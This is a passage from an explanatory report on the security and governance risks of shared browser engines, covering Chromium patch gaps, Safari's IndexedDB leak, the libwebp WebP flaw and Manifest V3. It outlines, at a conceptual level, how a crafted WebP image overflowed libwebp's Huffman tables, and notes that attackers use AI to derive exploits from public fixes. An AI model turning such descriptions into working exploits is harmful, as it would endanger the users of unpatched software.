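Google could in principle keep the fix itself private until Chrome's update was ready. But Brave, Opera and Vivaldi build from the public code, so they would see the fix on the same day as attackers. Chrome's users would be safer, but users of the other browsers might be worse off unless Google gave those companies the code in advance. Sharing it with more companies would increase the chance of a leak.

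Since 11 September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it, as Constantin explains. The makers of downstream browsers are manufacturers too, so one flaw in V8 could presumably lead to separate reports about several products.

### Chromium inside other applications

Browsers usually update themselves within days. An application that uses Chromium to draw its windows can take much longer to get a fix, because the fix has to pass through more companies. A repair in V8 first goes into Chromium. The developers of the Electron framework then release a new version that includes it, and the application's maker has to adopt that version, test it and send it to customers.

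The AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf inherit Chromium through an extra step, because they are modified copies of Microsoft's editor VS Code, which uses Electron. In October 2025 the security firm OX Security reported that both editors contained old versions of Chromium with at least 94 flaws that Google had already fixed. Its researchers crashed Cursor using one of them, a V8 flaw that Google had fixed that July.

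A crash is much less serious than a stolen password, and a code editor opens fewer unfamiliar pages than a browser. But the editor has access to a company's source code and often to the keys for its servers. An Electron application can also give the pages it displays access to the user's files, which Chrome doesn't allow.

The maker of a product built on an older version of Chromium can try to add only the security fixes from a newer one, which developers call back-porting. In March, Vivaldi was still using Chromium 144 and back-ported both fixes from Chromium 146. Opera did the same in June with Chromium 148. Chromium's developers warn that back-porting doesn't always work. The old code may differ too much for the fix to fit, or the fix may consist of removing a feature that the product still uses. They support only the latest stable version and advise everyone else to stay on it.

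Even a browser maker that copies every labelled security fix may miss some dangerous bugs. Chromium's developers label a flaw as a security problem only if it affects Chrome as Google builds it. Compiling the same code with different settings can make an ordinary bug dangerous, and according to the FAQ, the company that does so is responsible for checking for this.

Google publishes Chrome for Testing, a version of Chrome that developers use for automated tests and that never updates itself. The FAQ warns against opening any untrusted website in it, because published fixes make its old flaws easier to exploit. An application that contains a year-old copy of Chromium carries much the same risk.

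### The security case for one engine

Sharing V8 gave five companies the same flaw, but it also let all five benefit from one researcher's report and one team's repair. Opera and Vivaldi did not have to discover the error in V8's sorting code or find someone who understood its compiler well enough to correct it. They took the new code and released it to their users within a day of Google.

Google's work for all of them has grown quickly in 2026. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 releases combined. The July edition of Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 370 more fixes for Chrome 151. Google (2026) counted another 327 for Chrome 152 in August and 230 for Chrome 153 in September, bringing the total for the five versions to 1,999.

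AI explains much of the increase. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* describes a system in which one group of agents proposes repairs, another agent criticises them, and others then write tests, before a human developer reviews the result. The system now drafts repairs for most of the flaws Google learns about. Other tools check new code before release, and in May they stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Outside researchers had also sent in more reports by March than in all of 2025.

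Google argues that "an increase in bugs found and fixed is not a sign of failure". That is reasonable, since the flaws were in the code before anyone found them. A small company's own engine would also have flaws, with far fewer people looking for them.

It would also attract fewer attackers, though obscurity helps less against spies who target a particular victim and will attack whatever browser that victim uses. Even so, a second engine would have made more work for BlueMoon's users. Their V8 attack did not work on Firefox, so to reach a company that used both Firefox and a Chromium browser, they would have needed either another flaw or a victim who opened the link in the Chromium browser.

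A shared engine may be better than one a small company could make, whereas the beta-factor example near the start assumed that products were equally reliable with and without a shared component. Suppose that in any month an engine written by a small company has a 4 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that attackers use, and a shared engine has a 1 in 100 chance. Among ten browsers, an average of 0.4 are under attack in a given month if they have separate engines, compared with 0.1 if they share one. Sharing therefore cuts the average user's risk to a quarter. But all ten browsers are then under attack together about once every eight years, which would practically never happen with independent engines.

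These figures are invented, and the real ones are hard to get because the number of known attacks on an engine depends on its popularity as well as how well it is made. Still, Brave or Vivaldi would struggle to match the 1,999 fixes, even with its own AI agents. For a company of that size, using Chromium is probably safer as long as it keeps up with Google's releases. The argument is weaker for Microsoft, which could afford a large security team for its own engine.

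### The pace of attacks and repairs in 2026

Attackers used at least seven Chrome flaws between January and early September 2026. SecurityWeek (2026) counts the sorting flaw as the sixth. The second V8 flaw in BlueMoon, which Google repaired on 8 September, brings the total to seven. One of the two March flaws was in Skia, the graphics library that Ladybird shares with Chrome.

Attackers are known to have used seven flaws, a small number beside the 1,999 that Google repaired. But each repair is public and gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes, and with AI tools they can examine many more of these clues than before.

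Google has responded by releasing updates more often. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) explains that Chrome had received a new version every four weeks since 2021, with weekly security updates in between since 2023. From Chrome 153, new versions come every two weeks. Google is also trying out two security updates a week. A fix finished at a random time waits an average of three and a half days for a weekly update, and half as long for a twice-weekly one.

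Google released at least one update in the week before 3 September but left the fix for the sorting flaw out of it, so more frequent updates alone would not have been enough. The two-week cycle should help more in such cases, because a fix left out of an update still reaches users with the next full version, which now arrives sooner.

It is unclear how short the gap needs to be. HotHardware reports that attackers with AI tools can now work out a flaw from its fix in hours, in which case even two updates a week would leave time for an attack. The BlueMoon evidence supports a longer estimate, because three weeks passed between the public fix and the first attack that Proofpoint saw, although the kit may have been ready earlier. Google is also working on "dynamic patching", which would apply some fixes without restarting the browser.

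This puts pressure on companies that build on Chromium. Edge moved to a two-week release cycle on 27 August, according to Microsoft (2026), shortly before Chrome. Google still offers a slower version, Extended Stable, and Vivaldi was using Chromium's Extended Stable code in March. But Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* now recommends the two-week version as the most secure choice for companies that embed Chromium. If Google makes the twice-weekly updates permanent, a browser maker that needs four days to merge each one into its own code will always be at least one update behind.

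## Two flaws that switching browsers did not avoid: Safari in 2022 and WebP in 2023

The V8 attack of September 2026 did not work on Firefox, so an Edge user could have switched to Firefox while waiting for Microsoft's fix. Switching browsers gave no protection against two earlier flaws. In January 2022, every browser an iPhone owner could install had the same privacy leak, because Apple required them all to use WebKit. In September 2023, Chrome and Firefox, which have different engines, turned out to have the same flaw because both used the same library to read images.

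### How Safari 15 leaked the names of databases

Websites can store data on a visitor's device through a browser function called IndexedDB. A calendar site might keep next week's appointments there so that they load quickly. The site's developers name each database, and other sites should not be able to see that name because the same-origin policy, a basic rule of browser security, bars scripts from one origin from reading another origin's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in a page's address.

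Safari 15 broke this rule. Whenever a site used a database, the browser created a database with the same name in every other open tab and window of the session. Although the copies were empty, a hostile page could ask the browser for a list of databases and read their names, according to *Exploiting IndexedDB API information leaks in Safari 15* (2022) by Fingerprint, the fraud-detection company that found the flaw.

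Most database names are particular to one site, so the list showed which other sites the user had open. YouTube, Google Calendar and Google Keep also put the user's Google ID number in the database name, and anyone with that number could usually get at least the account's profile picture from Google. If someone was signed in to both a work account and a private one, each account had its own database, so the page could link both accounts to the same person.

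The user didn't have to click anything. A page in a background tab could keep checking the list, or open a site such as YouTube in a pop-up window and read the name that appeared.

The leak did not expose passwords or the contents of other pages, and it revealed far less than a complete browsing history. Fingerprint checked the home pages of the 1,000 most visited sites and found just over 30 that used a database as soon as they loaded. The company expected the true number to be much higher, because many sites create a database only after the user signs in or opens another page.

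### Why iPhone owners had to wait

Fingerprint reported the leak to WebKit's developers on 28 November 2021 and made it public on 14 January 2022. Apple fixed it in Safari 15.3 on 26 January, 59 days after the report and 12 days after publication.

During those 12 days, Mac owners could use Chrome or Firefox, which have their own engines on a Mac. iPhone owners could install browsers with the same names, but these leaked just as Safari did, because rule 2.5.6 of Apple's App Store required every app that browses the web to use WebKit. Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns against the rule, quotes it in full.

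Switching from Safari to Chrome or Brave on the iPhone could expose more of a user's private browsing. Safari kept each private tab in a separate session, so a page could detect only sites the user had visited earlier in the same tab. Chrome and Brave put all private tabs in one session, so a page in one tab could also detect sites from the others.

Bruce Lawson, who had defended Opera's move to WebKit in 2013, was now campaigning against Apple's rule. In MacRumors' *Web Developers Form Advocacy Group to Allow Other Browser Engines on iOS* (2022), he cited the leak as a reason not to believe the rule was meant to protect users' security and privacy.

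### The security argument for one engine on the iPhone

Apple argues that browser engines are a security risk because they process code from every page the user opens, some of it hostile, and can see passwords and messages. In *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union*, it calls them "one of the most common attack vectors for bad actors". It also argues that if every browser on the phone uses WebKit, one Apple update repairs them all, including those their makers no longer maintain.

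Apple wants to prevent apps from running outdated browser engines, as the code editors Cursor and Windsurf do with their old copies of Chromium. An iPhone browser can't carry an outdated copy of its own, because its engine is part of the phone's operating system.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered this argument in *Mobile browsers and cloud gaming* (2025). It accepted that the rule reduces the risk of browsers running on outdated engines, but concluded that Apple could manage that risk by setting minimum security standards. It found that other engines are about as secure as WebKit, and noted that Apple has no such rule on the Mac. It also found that the rule limits some protections. Microsoft and Mozilla said the rule kept them from fully offering features such as site isolation, which makes it harder for a hostile site to attack other sites open in the same browser.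 Without the rule, browser makers could also release security updates more often than Apple's system allows.

The CMA's argument seems stronger. A single update that reaches everyone is an advantage, but it also means everyone waits when Apple is slow, as it was in the winter of 2021, when it took almost 60 days to fix the IndexedDB leak. Under Apple's current conditions, other companies that use their own engines should resolve most flaws within 30 days, though complex ones may take longer.

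Another defence of the rule is that it keeps Google's engine from taking over the iPhone as well. According to Frontend Focus, Jen Simmons, who works with web developers for Apple, asked whether anyone wanted "a 95% Chromium browser world". That is a fair description of Android, where Google allows other engines. The CMA puts Blink's share there at 95 percent or more and Gecko's at 3 percent.

The rule therefore adds variety among phones as a whole. In 2023, between 50 and 60 percent of British smartphone users had an iPhone and the rest had Android, which is close to the split that Geer and colleagues wanted for operating systems. A flaw in Blink or WebKit can't reach both groups of phones. But iPhone owners can't switch to another engine when WebKit fails.

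Lifting the rule would probably not remove that variety quickly. Safari had 88 percent of browser use on British iPhones in December 2024, so WebKit would keep most of its users even if every other iPhone browser changed engines. But the variety could still shrink if sites started telling iPhone owners to install Chrome instead of fixing their pages for Safari.

### What the laws have changed

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms, has required Apple to allow other engines on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. Apple requires an engine to pass 90 percent of the Web Platform Tests, which Ladybird would probably do. The engine's maker must also use memory-safe programming languages or similar protections for all code that handles web content, and must fix flaws promptly. These conditions are much like the minimum standards the CMA had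 in mind.

Browser makers object more to the condition that the app be available only in the EU. According to *Apple's conditions for other iOS browser engines in the EU* (2026), people who already have Firefox on their iPhones could not get Gecko through an ordinary update. They would have to install a second Firefox and move their bookmarks and passwords to it, and Mozilla would have to maintain both versions. Mozilla wants one set of rules for the whole world before it starts work, according to Cubbins (2026) in *Mozilla refuses to build an EU-only Gecko*.

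Japan's smartphone competition law led Apple to allow other engines there from iOS 26.2, on nearly the same terms. Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in Japan* adds a restriction for apps that aren't browsers but open web pages in-app, as many social media apps do. Such an app may contain another engine only if the app's developer is responsible for a distinct engine. Google would qualify, but a company that builds on a fork of Chromium probably would not.

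Nothing has changed yet for iPhone owners in the UK. On 22 October 2025 the CMA designated Apple as having "strategic market status", which lets the regulator set rules for Apple's mobile platform. It has since worked on app stores and contactless payments, and it lists removal of the WebKit restriction under "What's next".

No iPhone browser has launched with its own engine anywhere, according to a Mozilla post of 20 November 2026 quoted in a later update to *Apple’s Browser Engine Ban Persists, Even Under the DMA* (Tsai, 2025). The obstacle isn't mainly technical. Brave has a version with Blink running on an iPhone, though its chief executive, Brendan Eich, thinks a launch is unlikely (Cubbins, 2026, *Brave has a Blink-powered iOS browser running*). A prototype of Edge with Blink beat Safari by 28.6 percent in Speedometer 3.1, a test of how fast a browser runs web applications (Saleem,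 2026, *Apple Tried To Lock Down Browsers On iOS Via Safari's WebKit Engine*).

At a 2025 workshop on the EU law, Apple said that Google and Mozilla had everything they needed to launch browsers with their own engines on iPhones in the EU and had "chosen not to do so". This is true in the narrow sense that the law lets them launch. But an engine for iPhones in the EU takes about as much work as one for iPhones worldwide, and each company would have to rebuild its user base from zero. Opera gave up its own engine, Presto, because of a similar calculation.

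On 23 November 2026, Open Web Advocacy, Mozilla, Brave and others asked the European Commission to begin formal enforcement against Apple. The Commission said it was in talks with Apple but has not said whether it will go further.

### A flaw in reading images

More browser engines on the iPhone would have helped with the IndexedDB leak, but not with the flaw that became public in September 2023. That flaw was in libwebp, Google's free library for reading and writing WebP images. WebP is a common image format on the web, and Cloudflare's *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability* found libwebp in virtually every application that handles WebP images. Chrome and Firefox both used the library because writing another WebP decoder would have gained them little.

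WebP can compress an image without losing any detail, partly by using Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. In a picture of a clear sky, a common shade of blue might take two bits and a rare shade of red might take nine. The best codes differ from image to image, so each file describes its own. libwebp uses that description to build lookup tables before it decodes the picture.

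The library set aside a fixed amount of memory for these tables, enough for the largest ones that valid descriptions could produce. However, it finished checking whether a description was valid only after it had written the table. In Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, the security researcher Ben Hawkes describes how he and another researcher worked out an image that could exploit this. The image contained four valid descriptions whose tables were as large as possible, followed by an invalid fifth. While building the fifth table, libwebp wrote past the end of its memory, by as much as 400 bytes in some of Hawkes's tests, before rejecting the image. An attacker who can overwrite neighbouring memory this way may be able to take control of the program.

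The repaired version first goes through each description without writing anything, and stops if it is invalid.

Google had tested this part of libwebp for years by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered files to see whether any crash it. Fuzzing was very unlikely to find this flaw, because triggering it requires four completely full tables followed by a fifth that is wrong in a specific way. If a single bit is off, the library reports an error and stops safely. After the repair, Google released a new fuzzer aimed at the code that builds the tables, but Hawkes ran it for a while and it didn't find the flaw either. A library that many products share gets more testing than most, but here all the testing missed the same flaw. Hawkes suspected that whoever found it had done so by reading the code.

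### Who fixed it and when

The WebP flaw probably came to light through an attack that didn't involve a browser. In early September 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that attackers had used iMessage to install Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on the iPhone of a person working for a civil society organisation in Washington. The victim did not have to open anything.

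Apple reported a flaw in WebP to Google on 6 September. The next day it released updates for iPhones and Macs that repaired ImageIO, the part of its operating systems that reads images. A fix also appeared in libwebp's public code that day. Google updated Chrome on 11 September, and Mozilla updated Firefox a day later. Neither Apple nor Google had said that the iPhone flaw and the Chrome flaw were the same, but Hawkes thought it likely from the dates.

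The fix was public for four days before Chrome's users received it, and attackers could study it during this patch gap. Android's own shared code for reading images also uses libwebp, and Hawkes warned that apps such as Signal and WhatsApp might be open to attack through it. Android's users waited longer for the fix, which Google included in Android's October security update and phone makers then had to pass on.

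Many other programs contained the library. GitLab's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) warns about a package for Rust, a language designed to prevent this kind of memory error. The package was still vulnerable because it passes images to libwebp, which is written in C. The warning also refers to fixes for the image tools ImageMagick and Honeyview. OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) links to 90 notices from downstream projects, most of them Linux distributions.

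The makers of some of these programs may have lost time because of how Apple and Google labelled the flaw. Apple recorded it as a flaw in ImageIO, and Google as a flaw in Chrome. Someone who maintained a photo viewer had little reason to read a notice about Chrome. The security analyst Will Dormann, whose post appears in a message published by Openwall (2023), asked whether both companies had found a flaw in libwebp and assigned it to their own products. A separate notice naming the library came out on 25 September, two weeks after Chrome's update, according to Snyk's *Heap-based Buffer Overflow Affecting webmproject/libwebp package* (2023). The original record now names libwebp too.

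Sharing a component through the operating system made the repair simpler. When Apple fixed ImageIO, it also fixed every iPhone app that used ImageIO to read images. A program that included its own copy of libwebp needed a separate update, and its developer first had to know that the copy was there.

### Shared parts below the engine

Counting engines would not have revealed this shared flaw. A company that gave half its staff Chrome and the other half Firefox would have exposed both halves to it, even though the two products seem independent.

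Even a very reliable shared library can undo most of the benefit of having two engines. In the earlier example, each of the two engines failed in one month out of 1,000, and all ten products failed together about once in a million months. Suppose both engines contain the same image library, which fails in one month out of 10,000. The library is ten times as reliable as either engine, but all ten products now fail together about once in 10,000 months, a hundred times as often as before.

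That figure is a worst case, because a shared flaw is not always enough for a complete attack. The iPhone attackers also needed a second flaw, in how Apple's software handled a certain kind of attachment, to get their image past the sandbox that protects iMessage. That second flaw would not have helped them attack Firefox on a PC.

Other shared libraries have had similar flaws. *Researching BLASTPASS* notes that Apple and Google soon had to repair one in libvpx, a video library from a sister project of WebP. Before that, attackers had used a flaw in FreeType, a library for drawing fonts, and that flaw also affected Chrome.

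Finding such parts requires listing the libraries inside each product, and then the libraries inside those. Apple's conditions for other engines require something close to this, since the makers of those engines must watch for flaws in all the outside code they use. For a product that runs on someone else's servers, the list would also have to include infrastructure, which rival AI services can share (see the section on the outages of 3 September 2026).

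## Manifest V3: one company's decision and the browsers built on its code

Google planned Manifest V3, a new version of Chromium's extension system, whereas the flaws in V8 and libwebp were accidents that every company that had shipped them wanted fixed. Google announced Manifest V3 in 2018 and completed the switch in Chrome in 2026, although some of the companies that build on Chromium disliked it. The change removed the function that the most powerful ad blockers depended on.

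An extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as ad blocking or a password manager. Each one contains a file called a manifest, which lists its name, the permissions it needs and the version of the extension rules it follows. An extension written for Manifest V2 must be at least partly rewritten to run as a V3 extension.

### How ad blockers stop a request

When you open a news page, the browser usually sends dozens of requests for text, pictures and scripts, and some of them go to advertising companies. An ad blocker works mainly by stopping those requests.

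Under Manifest V2, an extension could block or redirect requests through an interface called webRequest. Before sending each request, the browser gave the extension details such as the address, the type of file and the page requesting it. The browser then waited while the extension ran its own code on those details and returned an instruction to send, cancel or redirect the request.

The replacement in Manifest V3 is called declarativeNetRequest. The extension gives the browser a list of rules in advance, such as "block scripts from ads.example on every other site". The browser checks each request against the list, so the extension doesn't need to see the request. A V3 extension can still use webRequest to watch requests, but it can block them that way only if a company's administrators installed the extension on their staff's computers.

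An extension that runs its own code can base its decision on anything it can calculate, whereas a declarativeNetRequest rule can use only the conditions that the browser's developers included. For example, uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, lets users block any picture or video above a certain size. A declarativeNetRequest rule cannot do this because it cannot compare two numbers.

### How many rules an extension may have

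Google first proposed a limit of 30,000 rules per extension. EasyList, the best-known list of ads to block, alone was longer than that. Jiang (2021), in *[Declarative Net Request] Feature announcement*, described a looser system that began with Chrome 89. Each extension is guaranteed 30,000 rules and can take more from a pool shared with the user's other extensions.

Those limits apply to static rules, which come with the extension and which its developer can change only by releasing a new version. An extension can also add dynamic rules while it is running, and these remain after the browser restarts, according to Google's documentation. Dynamic rules are useful when a site suddenly changes how it delivers ads or when a user wants to block something specific.

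Google at first allowed only 5,000 dynamic rules. Its *Improving content filtering in Manifest V3* explains that nobody at the Chrome Web Store reviews these rules before they take effect, so a dishonest developer could add one that redirects shoppers through a link to earn a commission. A rule that only blocks a request can't do that kind of harm, so Google later raised the limit to 30,000 for "safe" rules such as blocking and kept it at 5,000 for riskier ones.

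Google also let an extension use 50 sets of static rules at once, up from 10. A web standards group in which browser makers and extension authors discuss these interfaces had asked for only 20. So Google responded to complaints about the limits, but it did not give extension authors back the ability to block requests with their own code.

### Google's reasons and the objections

Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* describes the aims as better security, privacy and performance, and extensions that people can trust. Manifest V3 plausibly serves each of these aims. It bans extensions from downloading and running code that was not in the version Google reviewed. An ad blocker that only supplies rules doesn't need to see every address its user visits, and the browser no longer has to wait for an extension to check a request before sending it.

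The digital-rights group EFF accepted most of the ban on outside code but rejected the rest of the argument. It said Manifest V3 would not stop malicious extensions and would make legitimate ones less capable. The first objection is strong, because an extension can spy on its user just by watching requests, which V3 still allows. EFF also expected browsing to become slower. A blocked ad takes no time to download, so a fast filter that lets more ads through could make pages load more slowly than a slower one that blocks them.

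Google also earns most of its money from advertising. Its ad revenue passed $146 billion in 2021, according to the judge in the American case about its search engine. That gives it an obvious interest in weaker ad blockers, though it doesn't prove that this interest was the motive. Apple, which sells far less advertising, made a similar change in Safari. In 2015 it introduced ad blockers that supply their rules in advance, and by 2019 it had phased out the older kind on the Mac.

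Some ad blocker developers came to accept the change. Google's *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* quotes Andrey Meshkov, AdGuard's chief technology officer, who praised the Chrome team for listening and hoped that ad blockers would "be able to continue being up to the task". Google chose that quotation, but AdGuard's business depends on blocking ads well.

*Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared V2 and V3 versions of popular ad blockers on websites that carry ads and found no statistically significant loss in the blocking of ads or trackers. Neowin's *Google Chrome is killing all uBlock Origin bypasses* (2026) is more critical of uBlock Origin Lite, the V3 version of uBlock Origin, but it describes Neowin's own experience and includes no measurements. For someone who installs an ad blocker and never opens its settings, the loss from V3 is probably small. The paper's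 comparison doesn't cover advanced features such as blocking by file size, or how quickly a developer can respond when a site starts to evade the blocker.

### The phase-out in Chrome

Google planned to switch off Manifest V2 in January 2023, but postponed this while it worked on extension developers' complaints. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* records the actual phase-out.

| Date | Change |
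|---|---|
| January 2022 | The Chrome Web Store stops accepting new public V2 extensions |
| June 2022 | The store stops accepting new private ones |
| June 2024 | Test versions of Chrome start to warn users who have V2 extensions |
| October 2024 | Chrome starts to disable V2 extensions, but users can turn them back on |
| March 2025 | Chrome disables them by default for everyone |
| July 2025 | Users of Chrome 138 can no longer turn them back on |
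| 31 August 2026 | Google removes the remaining V2 extensions from the store |

Companies could keep V2 extensions running on their own computers until Chrome 139. Some users kept them running longer by changing hidden settings. Chrome 150 removed the main setting, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in June that Chrome 151 would remove the rest of the old code.

The other companies had years of notice, which they never get with a flaw in V8, and they used the time in different ways.

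### What the other browsers did

Microsoft (2020) announced that Edge would adopt Google's change, to protect its users and to reduce the differences between browsers that developers had to handle. According to Microsoft (2026), Edge would gradually turn off V2 extensions in the months after August 2026 and finish with ordinary users by the end of the year, about 21 months after Chrome disabled them by default. Companies have until early 2027.

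Opera still supports V2 extensions. In June 2026, after reports that it was about to drop them, Opera told Neowin that its "position is unchanged". Its privacy and security team said Opera would support them for as long as it technically could.

Brave has kept support for only four Manifest V2 extensions: uBlock Origin, AdGuard, NoScript and uMatrix, all of which block ads, scripts or trackers. It has promised to support them for as long as it can, provided their authors cooperate. Other V2 extensions stop working in Brave when Google removes them from its store.

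Vivaldi said it would keep Manifest V2 for as long as the code was in Chromium, and expected that to end in June 2025. In its *Manifest v3 update*, the company agreed that Manifest V2 extensions could slow pages down and that Manifest V3's ban on outside code was good for security.

Brave and Vivaldi also have their own built-in ad blockers, which don't use the extension system. Jane writes in *Manifest V3, webRequest, and ad blockers* that Vivaldi built its blocker in 2020 because of Manifest V3. A built-in blocker is probably the safest response for a small company. The company has to maintain one feature that it wrote and understands, and Google can't remove that feature by changing its extension rules. But the company's blocker may not do everything that uBlock Origin did.

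Firefox has its own engine and extension code, so Google's decision didn't remove anything from it. Mozilla added declarativeNetRequest but also kept the blocking form of webRequest, and the full version of uBlock Origin still works there. Mozilla's *[DNR] Replace MAX_NUMBER_OF_DYNAMIC_AND_SESSION_RULES*, an entry in its list of planned changes, adopts Chrome's distinction between safe and unsafe rules and the same limits of 30,000 and 5,000. Extension developers who write for Chrome first can then use the same rules in Firefox.

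### The cost of keeping what Google removes

While Google kept the Manifest V2 code in Chromium, a downstream browser could keep the old extensions working by leaving a setting on. Once Google deletes the code, the browser's maker has to restore it every time it adopts a new version of Chromium. Brave and Opera can do this because they have a copy of the code, unlike a firm that uses an AI model on its provider's servers (see the section on withdrawn and restricted models).

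Putting the old code back is easier than keeping it working. The code calls functions elsewhere in Chromium, and Google's engineers no longer have to check that their changes don't break it. Suppose each new version of Chromium has a one in ten chance of breaking it. With a new version every two weeks, the browser maker can expect two or three breakages a year, and the chance of a year without one is about 6 percent. The work also tends to grow. If Google redesigns a part that the old code relied on, the maker must either rewrite the old code or keep the old version of that part too, which can then also break. If this continues long enough, the maker takes on the work of maintaining a full fork, which Opera gave up its own engine to avoid.

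Some parts of Manifest V2 are much easier to keep than others, and webRequest, the function that ad blockers miss most, may be one of the easier ones. A developer at Vivaldi who posts as julien_picalausa explained that the difficulty usually lies in the code beneath an interface, not in the interface itself. He expected Google to redesign some of that code after Manifest V2 was gone, which would make parts of the old system impossible to maintain. But he thought the code beneath webRequest was unlikely to change much. That makes sense, since Chrome still uses webRequest for extensions that watch requests and for those that companies install on their own computers.

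A browser that can run V2 extensions also needs somewhere to get them. Brave and Vivaldi users normally install extensions from Google's Chrome Web Store. When Google removed the V2 extensions in August 2026, it also cut off their updates. An extension without updates becomes a security risk, so Brave disables all V2 extensions except its chosen four.

gHacks' *uBlock Origin Minus* predicted this problem before 2023. It pointed out that browser makers could change Chromium's code to keep Manifest V2, but would then have to run their own stores. Brave now hosts its four extensions itself. At first users had to switch to these copies by hand and lost their settings, but Chipp.in reports that Brave has since automated the switch and carries the settings over. Opera already had a store of its own. Running one properly means checking every new version for malicious code, and this is hard for a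 small company to do for thousands of extensions.

Extension authors also have to keep maintaining their V2 versions. Once Edge finishes its phase-out, few people on Chromium browsers will be able to use a V2 extension, and an author may decide that supporting those users is not worth the work. uBlock Origin is in a better position than most because its author still maintains the full version for Firefox, which shares much of the same code. So Brave and Opera can offer uBlock Origin partly because a browser with a different engine still supports it. Small engines helped each other in a similar way in the web shop example.

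### Two proposals that Google dropped

Downstream companies had an easier time with two other Google proposals. In 2021 Google tested Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), a way of choosing ads without the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between sites. Chrome used the sites a person had visited in the past week to place them in a group of thousands of people with similar browsing histories. A website could get the group's number from the browser and show ads to match.

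Critics objected that FLoC gave every site information about a visitor's other browsing. Brave and Vivaldi switched it off, and Edge and Opera did not enable it. Their users lost nothing, because websites worked without the number. Google ended the test that July and replaced FLoC with a simpler system called Topics, which it abandoned in 2025.

The second proposal, Web Environment Integrity, came from Google engineers in 2023. It would have let a website ask for a signed statement that a visitor's browser and device were genuine. The operating system's maker, for example, might issue the statement. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake clicks on ads and cheating in games.

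Brave said it would not include the feature, and Mozilla opposed it. Vivaldi's Julien Picalausa warned that refusing might not be enough, because if banks and video sites began to demand the statement, a browser that didn't supply one would be locked out of them. The engineers had foreseen this and suggested that browsers sometimes withhold the statement at random, so that sites couldn't rely on it. Google dropped the proposal that November and kept only a narrower version for Android apps that show web pages.

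Switching off a new feature is much easier than restoring one that Google has deleted. Brave could refuse FLoC with a small change to its code. To keep uBlock Origin, it has to maintain old code, host the extension and rely on the extension's author to keep developing it. But switching a feature off works only while websites don't require it. If enough sites had demanded the Web Environment Integrity statement, refusing it would have hurt Brave's users more than losing an ad blocker.

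These refusals protected people who used the other browsers, but none of them could have stopped Google from adding a feature to Chrome, which has most of the users. Google dropped both proposals after much wider criticism, including from web developers and companies with their own engines.

### Who decides what goes into Chromium

Anyone can read Chromium's code and propose a change to it. Each part of the code has listed owners, and one of them must approve a change before it goes in. Regular contributors, whether or not they work for Google, can become committers, who have the right to add approved changes. A new committer needs the support of three existing ones and no objection from the others, according to *What would a Chromium-only Web look like?* (Nottingham, 2022).

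*Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers* (Sreekanta, 2025) reports that Google made more than 100,000 changes to Chromium in 2024, about 94 percent of the total. All other contributors together made a little over 6,000. Google also runs thousands of servers to test the code, and estimates that maintenance costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, not counting new features. Hundreds of projects benefit from this work, including LG's home electronics and SpaceX's capsule control software.

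The same announcement introduced a fund at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects. Meta, Microsoft and Opera were its first members besides Google. The fund can pay developers to work on Chromium, which might slowly increase the number of experts outside Google, but it doesn't give its members any say over the project. Chromium stays under its existing governance, according to the Linux Foundation's *Supporters of Chromium-Based Browsers* page.

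A larger share of committers from outside Google would not have been enough to save Manifest V2. They could have offered to maintain the old code, but Google would still have decided which extensions Chrome ran and which its store accepted.

### Would one open engine be acceptable?

Nottingham, who has worked on web standards for many years, wrote his essay after hearing that some people in the Chromium community wanted a web with only one engine. He took the idea seriously and set out the case for it. Web standards already describe what a browser should do almost step by step, so companies could save much effort by sharing one engine. Pages would work the same way everywhere, and people could still choose a browser for features such as privacy protections. Many companies already share Linux, an open-source project, without much trouble.

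His objection is about who would make the decisions. The makers of the main engines have agreed to define the web together in standards organisations, chiefly the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). He admits this process is slow and messy, and that insiders can dominate it. But it has written procedures, elected leaders and a way to appeal, and it is open to governments, universities and disability advocates. In Chromium, anyone can see the code, but it is hard to see how the committers reach decisions or how to challenge them.

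In 2022 the CMA was worried about Google's plans for cookies, but it mostly watched to see how the standards process would deal with them. Nottingham argues that if a project dominated by Google replaced that process, governments would see no reason to hold back and would write their own detailed rules for browsers. He expects different countries to want different things on matters such as encryption and accessibility.

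Three browser engineers replied. Jake Archibald, who worked on Chromium, said a Chromium-only web was not a goal of the project and he knew the dangers of a monoculture from the days of Internet Explorer. Sam Sneddon, who had earlier spent more time around the Chromium community, had heard several people there speak well of the idea and considered them a notable minority. Jeffrey Yasskin, another Chromium engineer, also said it wasn't a goal, but thought it was fairly likely to happen anyway.

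Manifest V3 partly supports both sides. People who wanted the old ad blockers could move to Brave or Opera, as defenders of a shared engine would expect. But this was possible only because those two companies chose to pay to keep supporting the blockers, and users can't be sure how long that support will last. The W3C group that discussed extension rules won real improvements from Google but had no power to make it keep Manifest V2, so having several engines and a standards group didn't prevent the decision either.

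Nottingham's prediction about governments is harder to judge. The EU and Japan have since passed laws that affect browsers, while there are still three major engines. But those laws deal mainly with competition, such as which engines Apple must allow on the iPhone. They don't include the kind of rule he feared, which would dictate how an engine handles encryption.

### The American search case and the ownership of Chrome

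For a while it seemed that Google might lose control of Chromium. In August 2024 a US court found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search by paying companies such as Apple to make Google the only default search engine on their products. The Justice Department and a group of states then asked the court to make Google sell both Chrome and Chromium. Chrome sends searches to Google by default, and about 20 percent of all US searches are made in copies of Chrome that people downloaded themselves.

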